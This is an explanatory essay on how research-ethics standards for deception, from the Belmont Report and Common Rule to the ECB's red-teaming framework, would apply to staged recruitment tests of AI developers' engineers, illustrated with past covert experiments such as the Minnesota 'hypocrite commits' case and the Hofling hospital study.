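# Research-Ethics Standards for Deception, Applied to Simulated Recruitment Tests of AI Developers' Staff

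## What are the research rules on deception, and what kind of test would they judge?

A simulated recruitment approach is a staged attempt by an employer, or someone working for it, to persuade an employee to pass on protected information, without telling the employee that it is a test. Companies that build advanced AI have reason to consider running one. Their most valuable property is their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A spy may find it easier to win over one engineer than to break into a well-guarded network, and a company cannot easily tell in advance which engineers would refuse. Universities have faced a related problem for decades with experiments that work only if researchers mislead the participants, and regulators and ethics boards have set rules for when such deception is acceptable.

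Suppose an engineer with access to the weights hears from a consulting firm. The firm is false, and the engineer's own employer is behind it. The approach can then run through five steps:

1. The false firm makes contact and expresses interest in the engineer's expertise.
2. It pays the engineer for harmless work, such as a short paper based on public material.
3. It asks for information that the employer has not made public.
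4. It offers to buy secrets outright, up to and including the weights.
5. It threatens the engineer with some harm for refusing.

The employer can stop after any step. An approach that ends at Step 1 shows at most whether the engineer answers strangers and tells the security team about them. One that reaches Step 4 invites the engineer to do something that would be a serious crime if the buyer were real.

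### Real approaches

The early steps follow a pattern that US counterintelligence officials describe in real cases. In a video the FBI released in 2026, Roman Rozhavsky, the assistant director of its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, explained how foreign intelligence officers now recruit online. They use invented personas and online consulting companies, according to the law firm Steptoe. They may begin by asking for something innocuous, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, then move on to classified data or a company's proprietary information.

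On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consultancies. According to the seizure affidavit, the people running the sites had been creating them since November 2023. They advertised vague "consulting" jobs, paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed recruits for inside information. They deny that any foreign government was involved. A week earlier, the domestic security agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) had issued a joint warning about Chinese military intelligence recruiting through professional networking sites. Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) reports that the agencies named government and military staff first, then anyone with access to "classified or privileged information".

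That last phrase is broad enough to include an engineer at an AI company, but the 13 sites mainly targeted current and former holders of government security clearances. There is less evidence about AI developers themselves. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent its staff emails carrying malware. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails never reached the employees' corporate inboxes. The senders used a false identity, as the consultancy in Step 1 does, but they were trying to get someone to open an attachment rather than to recruit anyone.

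In April 2026, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to ask how they detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) presents the letters as a sign that lawmakers now worry about insiders' access as well as hacking. The letters are good evidence of that concern but do little to support any particular approach.

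The engineer's false consultancy is therefore inferred from similar cases. The inference seems fair, because the method is used against people who hold other secrets, and Rozhavsky named source code and research data among the things foreign actors want from private firms. Step 5 has the least evidence behind it. In the Justice Department's announcement, Rozhavsky spoke of attempts to "trick, recruit, or coerce" clearance holders, but the department went on to describe money, false identities and pressure for information, and described no threats.

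It is unclear whether any AI developer already stages such approaches to its own staff, and there is no well-known public example. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on personnel security at US AI companies, discusses background screening, training, access controls, logs of what employees ask internal models, and continuous vetting for the few people who could move raw weights. It also mentions a June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers AI companies federal help with vetting, but it does not discuss staged approaches. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that no company runs such tests, because staff who expect a test are harder to test, which gives a company good reason to keep quiet. For now, it is safest to treat the simulated approach as something a developer might adopt.

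### Where the rules came from

Modern research ethics began as a response to abuses. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the decisive case was the Tuskegee study, in which federal researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept depriving them of effective treatment long after it was generally available. Two years after the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission met for four days at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center in February 1976, deliberated monthly for nearly four years, and published its conclusions as the Belmont Report on 18 April 1979. *Read the Belmont Report*,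 the full text provided by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is short and mostly free of legal language.

The binding rules came later, in 1991, when HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a common regulation, known as the Common Rule. HHS's version is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). The rule stayed virtually unchanged until the agencies revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers have had to comply with the revised text since January 2019. The rule governs research that federal agencies support, so whether it binds a private company testing its own employees is a separate question.

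The Common Rule requires a committee called an institutional review board (IRB), known in most other countries as an ethics committee, to approve a study before it starts. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board reads the researchers' protocol, a written plan of what they will do, to whom and why. It checks that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that the researchers choose subjects fairly, protect privacy and obtain informed consent. The board can approve the plan, refuse it or demand changes, and it can stop a study already under way.

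### What the three principles demand

The Belmont Report sets out three principles. The first, respect for persons, means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and giving extra protection to those less able to do so. Under this principle, withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgment is disrespectful unless there is a compelling reason. The engineer in the example never decides whether to take the test, because the employer hides the one fact that decision would depend on.

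The second principle is beneficence, which the commission meant as an obligation rather than as kindness. It requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Those harms can be physical, psychological, legal, social or economic. Risks to the research subject normally carry special weight, although the commission accepted that other people's interests can sometimes justify them if the subject's rights are protected. An employer would have to weigh the engineer's possible distress, disgrace or lost job against a gain in security that goes mostly to other people, and cut every unnecessary step from the test.

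Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission had in mind the poor ward patients on whom earlier doctors experimented for the benefit of private patients. It warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. This engineer's access to the weights is a reason for selection that relates directly to the research question, but selecting by country of birth would put the burden on people who already face more suspicion than their colleagues.

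The three can conflict. The commission acknowledged this, and offered them as a framework for argument that would not settle every case.

### Consent, false statements and omissions

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research, given with an adequate understanding of what it involves. The commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must explain the purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits in a way that people can follow, and tell them that they can ask questions and withdraw at any time. The agreement must also be free of coercion and undue influence. The commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward or other overture with the same aim. It said that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority who can impose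 sanctions, as most employers can.

The commission's definitions of coercion and undue influence concern how researchers get people to join a study. The threat in Step 5 could be mistaken for coercion in this sense, and the offer in Step 4 for undue influence, but both are part of the simulated approach itself, and nobody has asked the engineer to join a study.

Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, guidance for the university's own researchers, defines deception as giving subjects false information or intentionally misleading them about some key aspect of the research. Examples include telling people that they did badly on a quiz, whatever their real score, and planting an actor who poses as a subject. Incomplete disclosure means withholding information, such as giving people a quiz without telling them that the researchers are interested in how background noise affects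 their concentration. The university classes incomplete disclosure as a type of deception and applies the same guidance to both, but the distinction between a false statement and an omission is still useful. A real consultancy that offered the engineer real work at the employer's request, without mentioning that request, would be omitting information, whereas a message from an invented firm would be making a false statement from the first contact.

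The Belmont Report deals only with omissions. It allows incomplete disclosure on three conditions: it is truly necessary to the goals of the research, any undisclosed risks to subjects are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing, which means telling people afterwards what happened and why. The report also tells researchers to distinguish cases in which disclosure would ruin the study from those in which it would only inconvenience the researchers.

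Researchers also may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, and they must always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The commission was probably picturing people who know they are in a study. Read literally, though, the second rule requires the false consultant to answer honestly if an engineer asks whether this is a security test, which would end the test.

The American Psychological Association's professional standard on deception, which Oregon State reproduces, also covers outright falsehood. It allows psychologists to deceive people only if the study's prospective value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive prospective participants about physical pain or severe emotional distress that the study can reasonably be expected to cause. They must explain the deception to participants as early as is feasible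 and let them withdraw their data.

### The five conditions for going without consent

The Common Rule lets an IRB waive informed consent altogether, or alter it by leaving out or changing part of what researchers would normally tell people. The conditions are in section 46.116(f)(3) of the regulation, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019). The board must find that all of them hold. In plain words:

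1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects, which is roughly the level of risk in ordinary life.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the research uses private information or biological samples that identify people, the researchers could not practicably do it with the identifying details removed.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
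5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects, or their legal representatives, additional pertinent information afterwards.

The list does not use the word "deception", but boards apply its conditions to deceptive studies because a person misled about a study has not given full informed consent to it.

The list resembles the three Belmont conditions but is stricter about risk. The commission limited only the risks that researchers hide from subjects, so a study with a larger risk could still pass if the subjects knew about it. The Common Rule's limit covers the research as a whole.

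Some sources still use shorter versions of the list. Oregon State's guidance has only four conditions because the 2017 revision added the one about identifying details. The Congressional Research Service condenses the list to three.

HHS intends to revise the rule again. On 1 July 2026 PRIM&R's *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a policy tracker kept by a US association for research-ethics professionals, recorded that the department was considering wider exemptions for certain low-risk research, clearer definitions of key terms and more flexibility over minor changes to protocols. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, places the plan at the proposed-rule stage, so no change has taken legal effect. "Undue influence" is one of the terms HHS wants to redefine, according to Gill (2026), *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent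 for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan. The department had not published its wording as of 20 September 2026, so the five conditions still stood as listed at that date. The wider exemptions could matter most to a test like the engineer's, because an exempt study does not generally need a waiver of consent.

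## Do these rules bind a company that tests its own staff?

They usually do not. The Common Rule applies only to research that involves human subjects and that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A private company that checks its own security with its own money normally falls outside the rule because it has no federal support and is not doing research in the legal sense.

### Federal support

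HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) applies the rule to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal department or agency that has adopted it. A company is not exempt merely because it is private, since the rule defines an institution as any public or private entity. If a company took a federal grant to study how engineers respond to false recruiters, it would, like a university, have to give the agency a written assurance that it will follow the rule and certify before starting that an IRB has approved the study.

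Federal support has to go to the research itself. A security test that an AI developer runs for its own purposes does not become federally supported research just because the company earns a great deal from selling models to the Defense Department.

Working with a university is probably the most likely way for a company's test to come under these rules. If a federal grant pays for a professor's work on the test, the federal rule applies to that work. Many universities also require IRB review of all research their staff do on people, whoever pays for it. That requirement is university policy rather than federal law, but the professor still has to comply.

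A professor who has no contact with the engineers and only analyses identifiable private records of how they responded is still studying human subjects under the rule, so handing over the data afterwards does not avoid the problem. Removing the names helps only if the professor could not readily work out who is who, which is hard to ensure when very few people have access to the weights.

State law can go further than the Common Rule, which expressly leaves such laws in force. The usual example is Maryland, whose statute lawyers commonly describe as applying the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. A developer with staff there should check the current wording before assuming that it is exempt because it receives no federal money. If that description is right, the developer's remaining defence would be that its test is not research.

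### Generalizable knowledge

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research, in section 46.102(l), as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition expressly includes testing and evaluation, so calling the project a test does not take it outside the rule if it is designed for that purpose.

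A company that tests whether the engineers on one team report strangers to the security department, and uses the answer to fix that team's training, is doing ordinary management. Suppose instead that it randomly gives half its engineers one kind of warning and half another, then stages the same approach to everyone to learn which warning works on engineers in general. That looks much more like research, although the company might have good internal reasons for doing it.

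Publication is evidence of what a test was designed to do, but it is not part of the definition. If a company decides a year later to describe its test in a blog post, that does not change the test's original purpose. But a company is designing the test for use outside the company if it plans a conference paper from the start, or means to give other AI developers results they can apply to their own staff.

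The rule has no separate exemption for companies improving their own procedures. When the agencies revised it, they proposed excluding some quality-assurance and quality-improvement work. They received about 90 comments, according to their explanation in the Federal Register (2017). Most supported the general idea, but some commenters worried that the rule would then cover everything outside the new exclusion. The agencies left the exclusion out of the final text. A company therefore has to rely on the definition of research, and it is debatable how that definition applies to a case like the two warnings.

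### Human subjects

A living person is a human subject if an investigator conducting research obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses their identifiable private information. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes, and "interaction" includes communication. Private information includes information about behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording.

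The engineer easily fits this definition. The false consultancy writes to the engineer, invents a situation and records the response, and the engineer doesn't know that anyone is watching. But the definition applies only where an investigator is "conducting research". If the test is ordinary management, the engineer is not legally a human subject, even if the experience closely resembles an experiment.

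### If a government agency runs the test

The same section lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research under the rule. One of them, at 46.102(l)(4), is "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions.

The exclusion applies to particular activities rather than whole agencies, and the rule gives the Central Intelligence Agency as an example of an agency that applies it. If intelligence officers staged an approach to find out whether a particular AI company was easy to penetrate, their agency could class this as an operation, and no IRB would need to review it. If they approached several hundred engineers to learn which personality traits predict acceptance, the project would be hard to class as anything but research, though the agency would still make that decision itself.

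Around 60 comments addressed this exclusion, a parallel one for criminal justice, or both, and most opposed them. Several commenters cited a 1997 memorandum in which President Clinton stated that classified research is subject to the Common Rule. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that they were writing down existing practice, and that the memorandum was about research, while the exclusion covered activities that had never counted as research. They had also dropped an earlier draft listing activities such as surveys, interviews and surveillance, because people might read the list too broadly or too narrowly.

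That reply is consistent in principle, but it does not resolve the commenters' worry, because the agency that wants to run an operation also decides whether it counts as one. The rule does require agency heads, who have the final say on whether an activity is covered, to exercise that judgment consistently with the Belmont principles.

A company cannot invoke the exclusion itself, because an agency has to authorize the activity. The exclusion could matter in a joint exercise with an agency. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that teams from US intelligence agencies try to break into the infrastructure of leading AI companies. The programme would begin with one or two volunteers and could become mandatory by its third year for developers with large federal contracts. They list insider access as one way an attacker might get in, but they do not propose staged recruitment.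 If such an exercise did include a staged attempt to recruit an engineer, the exclusion would probably cover it.

The answer is less clear if the FBI runs the test. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, which has its own version of the Common Rule. eCFR's *Title 28* shows that, as of June 2026, this version still opened with the wording from before the revision, so it may lack the explicit exclusion. The practical difference could be small, because the agencies say the exclusion only recorded how they already read the older rule.

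For the engineer's case, the likely results are:

| Who runs the test, and why | Federal tie | Research | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to check its own security | No | No | No |
| The company, to publish which training works | No | Yes | No, unless a state law extends it |
| The company, with a federal grant to study recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company and a university researcher, for a planned paper | Depends on funding | Yes | Yes if federal money supports it; otherwise university policy may still require review |
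| An intelligence agency, as an authorized operation | Yes | No, because of the exclusion | No |

### The "hypocrite commits" case

A project can fall outside the rules, or appear to, and still go badly wrong. The Linux kernel is the core of a free operating system that much of the world's computing depends on. Developers called maintainers review patches, which are changes submitted by other people. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the kernel developers five patches from two false accounts, according to a later Linux Foundation report quoted in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021). The researchers called their method "hypocrite commits", meaning patches that appear to fix a minor bug but help to create a more serious one. They wanted to know whether the maintainers would notice.

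The maintainers were in much the same position as the engineer at Step 1. They guarded something valuable, a stranger using a false name approached them in the course of their work, and nobody told them it was a test.

The researchers did not consult their IRB before the experiment. The board later reviewed the study and determined that it was not human research. The researchers said they had studied the patching process, not the behaviour of individuals. They also said they had a formal "exempt" letter, which seems to conflict with the board's finding, because exempt research does involve human subjects but is excused from most of the rule's requirements.

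The text of the rule gives the board's decision some support, since it defines a human subject as someone *about whom* the investigator obtains information. But this kind of review process consists largely of people reading patches and deciding what to do with them. A company testing an engineer could likewise argue that it is testing its reporting procedure and not its staff, and the argument would be no more convincing.

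Other specialists objected. David A. Wheeler criticized the researchers on the oss-sec mailing list (2021) for experimenting on people without prior consent and for going to the IRB only afterwards. Four other researchers had already complained in November 2020 to the chairs of the security conference that was to publish the paper. One of them commented under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the study was clearly research on human subjects, and that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent, including wasted time, is unethical.

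The public row began in April 2021, when another Minnesota developer posted a faulty patch produced by an experimental software tool. Kernel developers suspected that the deception was still going on, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university and to review all its earlier contributions. The deception was no longer going on, according to an LWN account cited in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

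On 21 April the heads of the university's computer science department acknowledged the ban, suspended the research and promised to investigate how it had been approved (Heimdahl and Terveen, 2021, *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*). Two days later the Linux Foundation asked the university for several things, including full disclosure and withdrawal of the paper. The researchers apologized on 24 April, according to the University of Minnesota's *Linux incident*, and withdrew the paper. On 9 May the department apologized again for an "inappropriately designed" project (University of Minnesota, 2021, *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*).

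The experiment did little direct technical damage. The Linux Foundation's advisory board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. LWN reports that the board also recommended an internal review process for the university's patches and a guide to best practice for researchers. Most of the harm was lost trust and hours of checking, and part of it fell on Minnesota developers who had nothing to do with the experiment.

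The IRB's label determined which rules applied, but it did not prevent any of this, because the maintainers cared about how the researchers had treated them. A company should expect its engineers to react similarly, and it has more to lose than the university did because it needs those engineers to report real recruitment approaches promptly and honestly.

### What security testing already forbids

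Companies that hire people to attack them have their own rules. The most relevant published example is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out how banks and other financial firms should test their live systems with realistic attacks. A red team plays the attacker, using intelligence about real threats. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the firm do not.

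Subject to legal advice, the framework allows testers to send people into the firm "under various guises" and to trick staff by email, by telephone or in person. The ECB notes that the firm's full consent will mitigate many of the legal concerns. The employer gives this consent without asking the employees.

But Section 4.1.4 says that contracts with the testers should list forbidden activities, such as blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. A footnote applies the same requirements to testers who work for the firm itself, so a company could not avoid them by using its own security team. Another section prohibits illegal and unethical actions generally and makes clear that the list is not complete.

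For the engineer, these limits rule out Step 5, the threat, and appear to rule out Step 4, the offer to buy secrets. A ban that excused simulated bribes would ban almost nothing, because everything a red team does is part of a simulation. Step 1 looks acceptable in principle, because it is the sort of ruse expected under the framework. Steps 2 and 3 are less certain. Payment for harmless work is not obviously a bribe, though it comes closer to one if the testers use it to make the later request harder to refuse.

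In cases like these, testers have to set their own limits. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires a written plan stating which techniques the testers may and may not use, "including ethical boundaries for social engineering", and how they will protect people's privacy. (Social engineering means manipulating people to get access or information.) The guidance does not define those boundaries. It also gives testers some freedom to improvise with techniques not in the plan, whereas researchers generally need IRB approval before changing a study.

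The framework's list of risks mostly covers systems, confidential data and interrupted services, whereas an ethics board would start with risks to the individual. The list does not mention distress to an employee or the effect of failing on their career. It is not meant to be exhaustive, and the ECB says that a test should not end in a pass or a fail, but that principle concerns the firm as a whole.

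The framework is guidance, although financial firms can use it to meet a binding duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on their technological resilience. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 sets out the detailed legal requirements for these tests. The ECB says that its test-plan guidance adds good practice from earlier tests to the legal minimum, so the ban on bribes and threats in the ECB's documents may not appear in the regulation. That would need to be checked before describing the ban as EU law. The framework does not oblige AI developers outside the financial sector to follow it, but they can choose to.

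### Should a company adopt research standards anyway?

The simplest argument for following these rules even where they don't bind a company is that their legal scope has little to do with harm. Whether the Common Rule applies depends on federal involvement and on what the project is designed to find out. An engineer who spends a week believing a foreign agent has made a threat is no better off because the employer paid for the test and kept the results private.

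Computer-security researchers have already had to adapt the older principles to work of this kind. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applies the three Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Researchers following it should identify everyone a project could affect, including people they never deal with directly. In a recruitment test, these would include the engineer's colleagues and perhaps real consultancies whose messages the staff will now distrust. The report was written for researchers, so applying it to a company's internal test extends it, but only slightly, because the methods and the people affected are so similar.

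Work on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to get passwords or other information, also offers support. In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), David Resnik and Peter Finn argue that such experiments can be ethical without informed consent if researchers keep the risks low and meet several other conditions. Mouton, Malan and colleagues, in *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research*, likewise argue that anyone doing this sort of research has ethical requirements to consider. So a company that adopted research standards might not have to give up covert tests, but it would have to justify each part of them.

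One objection is that employees are not research subjects. A research subject is usually a volunteer who owes the researcher nothing and can leave at any time. An engineer at an AI developer has signed a confidentiality agreement, is paid partly to keep secrets, and could do enormous damage by breaking the agreement. On this view, an employer that never checked whether its engineers kept the agreement would be negligent. It also makes no sense to give them a research subject's right to refuse, since those most likely to refuse might be the ones the company most needs to test.

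An employer cannot let staff opt out of security altogether, which is a good objection to copying the research rules word for word. But an engineer who has a duty to protect information has not necessarily agreed to every method of checking that they do. A bank may count the money in a cashier's till, but that does not give it the right to send someone to threaten the cashier. The engineer's duty weakens the case for requiring consent to each test. It has much less effect on the case for limiting harm, choosing the mildest method that will work and telling people the truth afterwards, because those requirements do not depend on the engineer having volunteered.

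The other main objection comes from the bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer, who has defended experiments by companies on their users and staff. Meyer points out that people often object when an organization compares two policies to see which is better, but not when it imposes one of them on everybody. The untested policy is also an experiment, since nobody knows what it will do, but nobody learns from it. A company that trains all its engineers to resist recruiters without checking whether the training works may leave both the engineers and the weights exposed. If research standards make testing slow and awkward, companies may prefer not to test.

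Meyer's argument seems right about much of what a security department does. It would be odd to demand more justification for comparing two training courses than for choosing one by guesswork. But the argument is most persuasive when each option would be acceptable on its own. Few people would accept an employer offering its engineers false bribes as ordinary policy, so including a false bribe in a comparison does not make it acceptable. The argument gives the company a good reason to find out whether its training works, but the company would still need a separate reason to use a false bribe to do so.

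## What happened when researchers secretly invited people to do wrong?

The share of people who agreed ranged from one in twenty to nearly everyone, depending on the experiment and on how the researchers made the request. In the experiment closest to the engineer's case, a private detective asked students to join a burglary. In others, a caller told nurses to give an overdose, exam graders found money with a paper, and people posing as customers asked firms to set up companies that could hide their owners. Everyone approached thought the request was real.

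### The burglary

In June 1972, burglars linked to President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The attempted cover-up led Nixon to resign in 1974, and many people blamed the affair on the bad character of those involved. West, Gunn and Chernicky of Florida State University suspected that ordinary people might agree to something similar in the right circumstances. They published their test in 1975 as "Ubiquitous Watergate".

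They approached 80 criminology students through someone most of the students knew as a local private investigator. The investigator presented a detailed plan to burgle an advertising agency and invited the student to join the team. The plan stayed much the same, but the researchers varied who wanted the burglary and what the student would get out of it. Later accounts usually give these results, with 20 students in each group:

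| What the investigator told the student | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The federal tax agency wanted the burglary and promised immunity from prosecution | 45% |
| The federal tax agency wanted the burglary but promised no immunity | 5% |
| A rival firm would pay, and the student would get $2,000 | 20% |
| There was no sponsor or payment, and the aim was to see whether the plan would work | 10% |

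Immunity raised the number of students who agreed from one to nine, which chance would rarely produce. Four students agreed when offered $2,000 and two agreed when offered no payment, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a promise of immunity matters but weak evidence about money, even though $2,000 then was worth more than $10,000 today.

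Sixteen of the 80 students (20%) agreed, but that figure depends on the mix of offers. At the rates observed, promising immunity to all 80 would have produced about 36 recruits, while making them all the tax-agency offer without immunity would have produced about four. A company that tested its engineers could likewise get a high or low rate from the same staff, depending on the offer.

It is also unclear what the students were agreeing to. No burglary took place, and students counted as agreeing if they accepted an invitation to a final planning meeting. Some might have backed out later. Others might have accepted because they were curious, or nervous about refusing someone who had just described a crime. Students offered immunity could even have believed the burglary was a legitimate government operation.

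An engineer's acceptance of a meeting at Step 4 would be just as hard to interpret, because the engineer might be planning to report the buyer afterwards. The employer could get a clearer answer by continuing the test until the engineer hands something over, but a longer test would do more harm.

### Precautions and Cook's objection

The researchers took precautions. According to accounts of the paper, they consulted a lawyer who was also a psychologist, and the state attorney's office found the procedure legally acceptable. When they debriefed students, they revealed the study's purpose gradually, explained why they had thought the deception necessary, and expressed regret for it. They encouraged each student to share any feelings about the study, good or bad, and tried to restore what they called the "equality" of the relationship.

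Singleton and Straits (2009), in *Answers to Textbook Exercises*, nevertheless describe the design as entrapment, because the researchers covertly encouraged people to commit illegal acts. They consider the greatest problem to be that students may feel embarrassed, guilty or anxious, and lose self-esteem, when they learn that their own answer incriminates them.

Stuart Cook, a psychologist who had led the American Psychological Association's work on research ethics, made a similar objection in a comment that the journal printed straight after the paper. Students who agreed might be left with guilt or a lower opinion of themselves. Singleton and Straits report that Cook argued such a study required the researchers to look for possible long-term effects and remove them.

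This objection is hard to answer with a good debriefing alone. The researchers could tell a student that the burglary was invented, but the student had still agreed to it. This is unwelcome self-knowledge: learning something painful about oneself from a test one did not choose. Legal clearance does not help much either, since it mainly protects people from prosecution.

Until the debriefing, the 64 students who refused each had reason to believe that a local investigator was planning a serious crime. They may have wondered whether to call the police. An engineer who turns down someone posing as a spy could have the same worry for much longer if the employer waits weeks to explain.

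### The nurses

Charles Hofling and colleagues ran their experiment in real hospital wards in the 1960s. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher phoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as a Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the authorization form in about ten minutes.

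Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the drug, even though they had never met the caller, hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list.

The drug was a harmless placebo. A hidden observer stopped each nurse before any of it reached a patient, and someone interviewed the nurse within about half an hour. These safeguards fully protected the patients but only partly protected the nurses. Some nurses were distressed, and they had to accept that they had been ready to give a double dose.

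The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, because most of the 33 were students and they answered without an impatient doctor on the phone. If it is sound, a company would learn little by asking its engineers whether they would resist a recruiter, which helps the case for a covert test.

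In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with changes that brought it closer to ordinary hospital work. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew and asked for an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were prepared to give it, compared with 21 of 22 in the original experiment. Because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

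The interviews suggest that the original result reflected inattention more than rule-breaking. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became annoyed if anyone refused.

Something similar could happen at Step 3. An engineer who gives the false consultancy a detail that the employer has never published may be disloyal, or may have heard it discussed at a conference and assumed it was public. If colleagues routinely discuss such details with outsiders, the problem is probably with the company's rules, and it would be unfair to blame that engineer.

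### The exam graders

Of the four experiments, the one in Burkina Faso most resembles an employer testing its own staff, because the researchers were the employer. In *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, Armantier and Boly (2008) describe hiring people in Ouagadougou, the capital, to grade 20 exam papers. The 11th paper came with money and a note that read "Please, find few mistakes in my exam paper". The graders learned that they were in an experiment only after they had finished. The researchers also ran a laboratory version in Montreal, where people knew from the start that they were taking part in research.

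The researchers then varied the size of the bribe, the graders' wage, and the chance of being caught and penalized. A higher wage made graders less likely to accept. A larger bribe increased corruption in Burkina Faso but had no effect in the Montreal laboratory. Older, more religious and more able graders were also less likely to take the money.

The 2008 paper found no significant effect of monitoring and sanctions on whether graders took the bribe, but Armantier and Boly (2011) conclude in *A controlled field experiment on corruption* that these measures can deter corruption. The 2011 paper also describes the effect of higher wages as ambiguous, because better-paid graders accepted fewer bribes but did more for the briber when they accepted. A company therefore could not assume that paying its engineers more would prevent corruption.

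In *On the effects of incentive framing on bribery*, Armantier and Boly (2014) gave graders economically equivalent contracts, described in terms of bonuses, penalties or both, and found that the description affected how corrupt the graders were. Some of what looks like an employee's weakness may therefore come from the employer's pay scheme.

Graders who accepted the bribe also marked the remaining nine papers less accurately and less consistently, except in the version with monitoring, where they did better on the last papers. The bribe may not be the whole cause, because people who take bribes may differ from others in ways that affect their work. Still, a company should not assume that an engineer will work as usual while a false recruiter is waiting for an answer.

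*Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso* (Armantier and Boly, 2013) is relevant to whether the deception was necessary. It reports an experiment run in a laboratory in a rich country, in a laboratory in a poor one and in the field. Several effects were statistically indistinguishable across the three settings. A board could reasonably ask why researchers should deceive anyone to study those effects if people who know they are in an experiment respond in much the same way. The size of the bribe was an exception, though, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none.

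The choice of participants also raises an objection of justice. The researchers chose Burkina Faso because they thought corruption matters most in developing countries, which is a relevant reason. But the people they tempted were looking for temporary work in a poor country, where extra money would have been harder to refuse than in Montreal. On the other hand, the grading job was created for the experiment, so a grader who took the bribe did not lose an established career, while an engineer who failed a recruitment test could.

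### The shell companies

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, three political scientists, tested firms instead of individuals. They posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. They wanted to know how easily a customer could get a shell company without the identity documents that international standards call for. A shell company has no real business of its own and can hide its owner.

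Their book, *Global Shell Games* (2014), is best known for finding that in nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. The researchers compared a plain request with others that hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. By the usual account, firms were less likely to reply when the request hinted at terrorism, and reminding them of the rules made little difference. Firms offered extra money were less likely to demand certified documents.

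Accounts of the project say that a university ethics board approved the deception. Approval would be usual for such research. In some field experiments, researchers pose as a third party and ask for information, and the people who answer typically never learn that they were in a study. *Subjects and Scholars Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* says that the Common Rule allows these studies and that IRBs mostly approve them, but that they seem to conflict with the norm that people should choose whether to take part.

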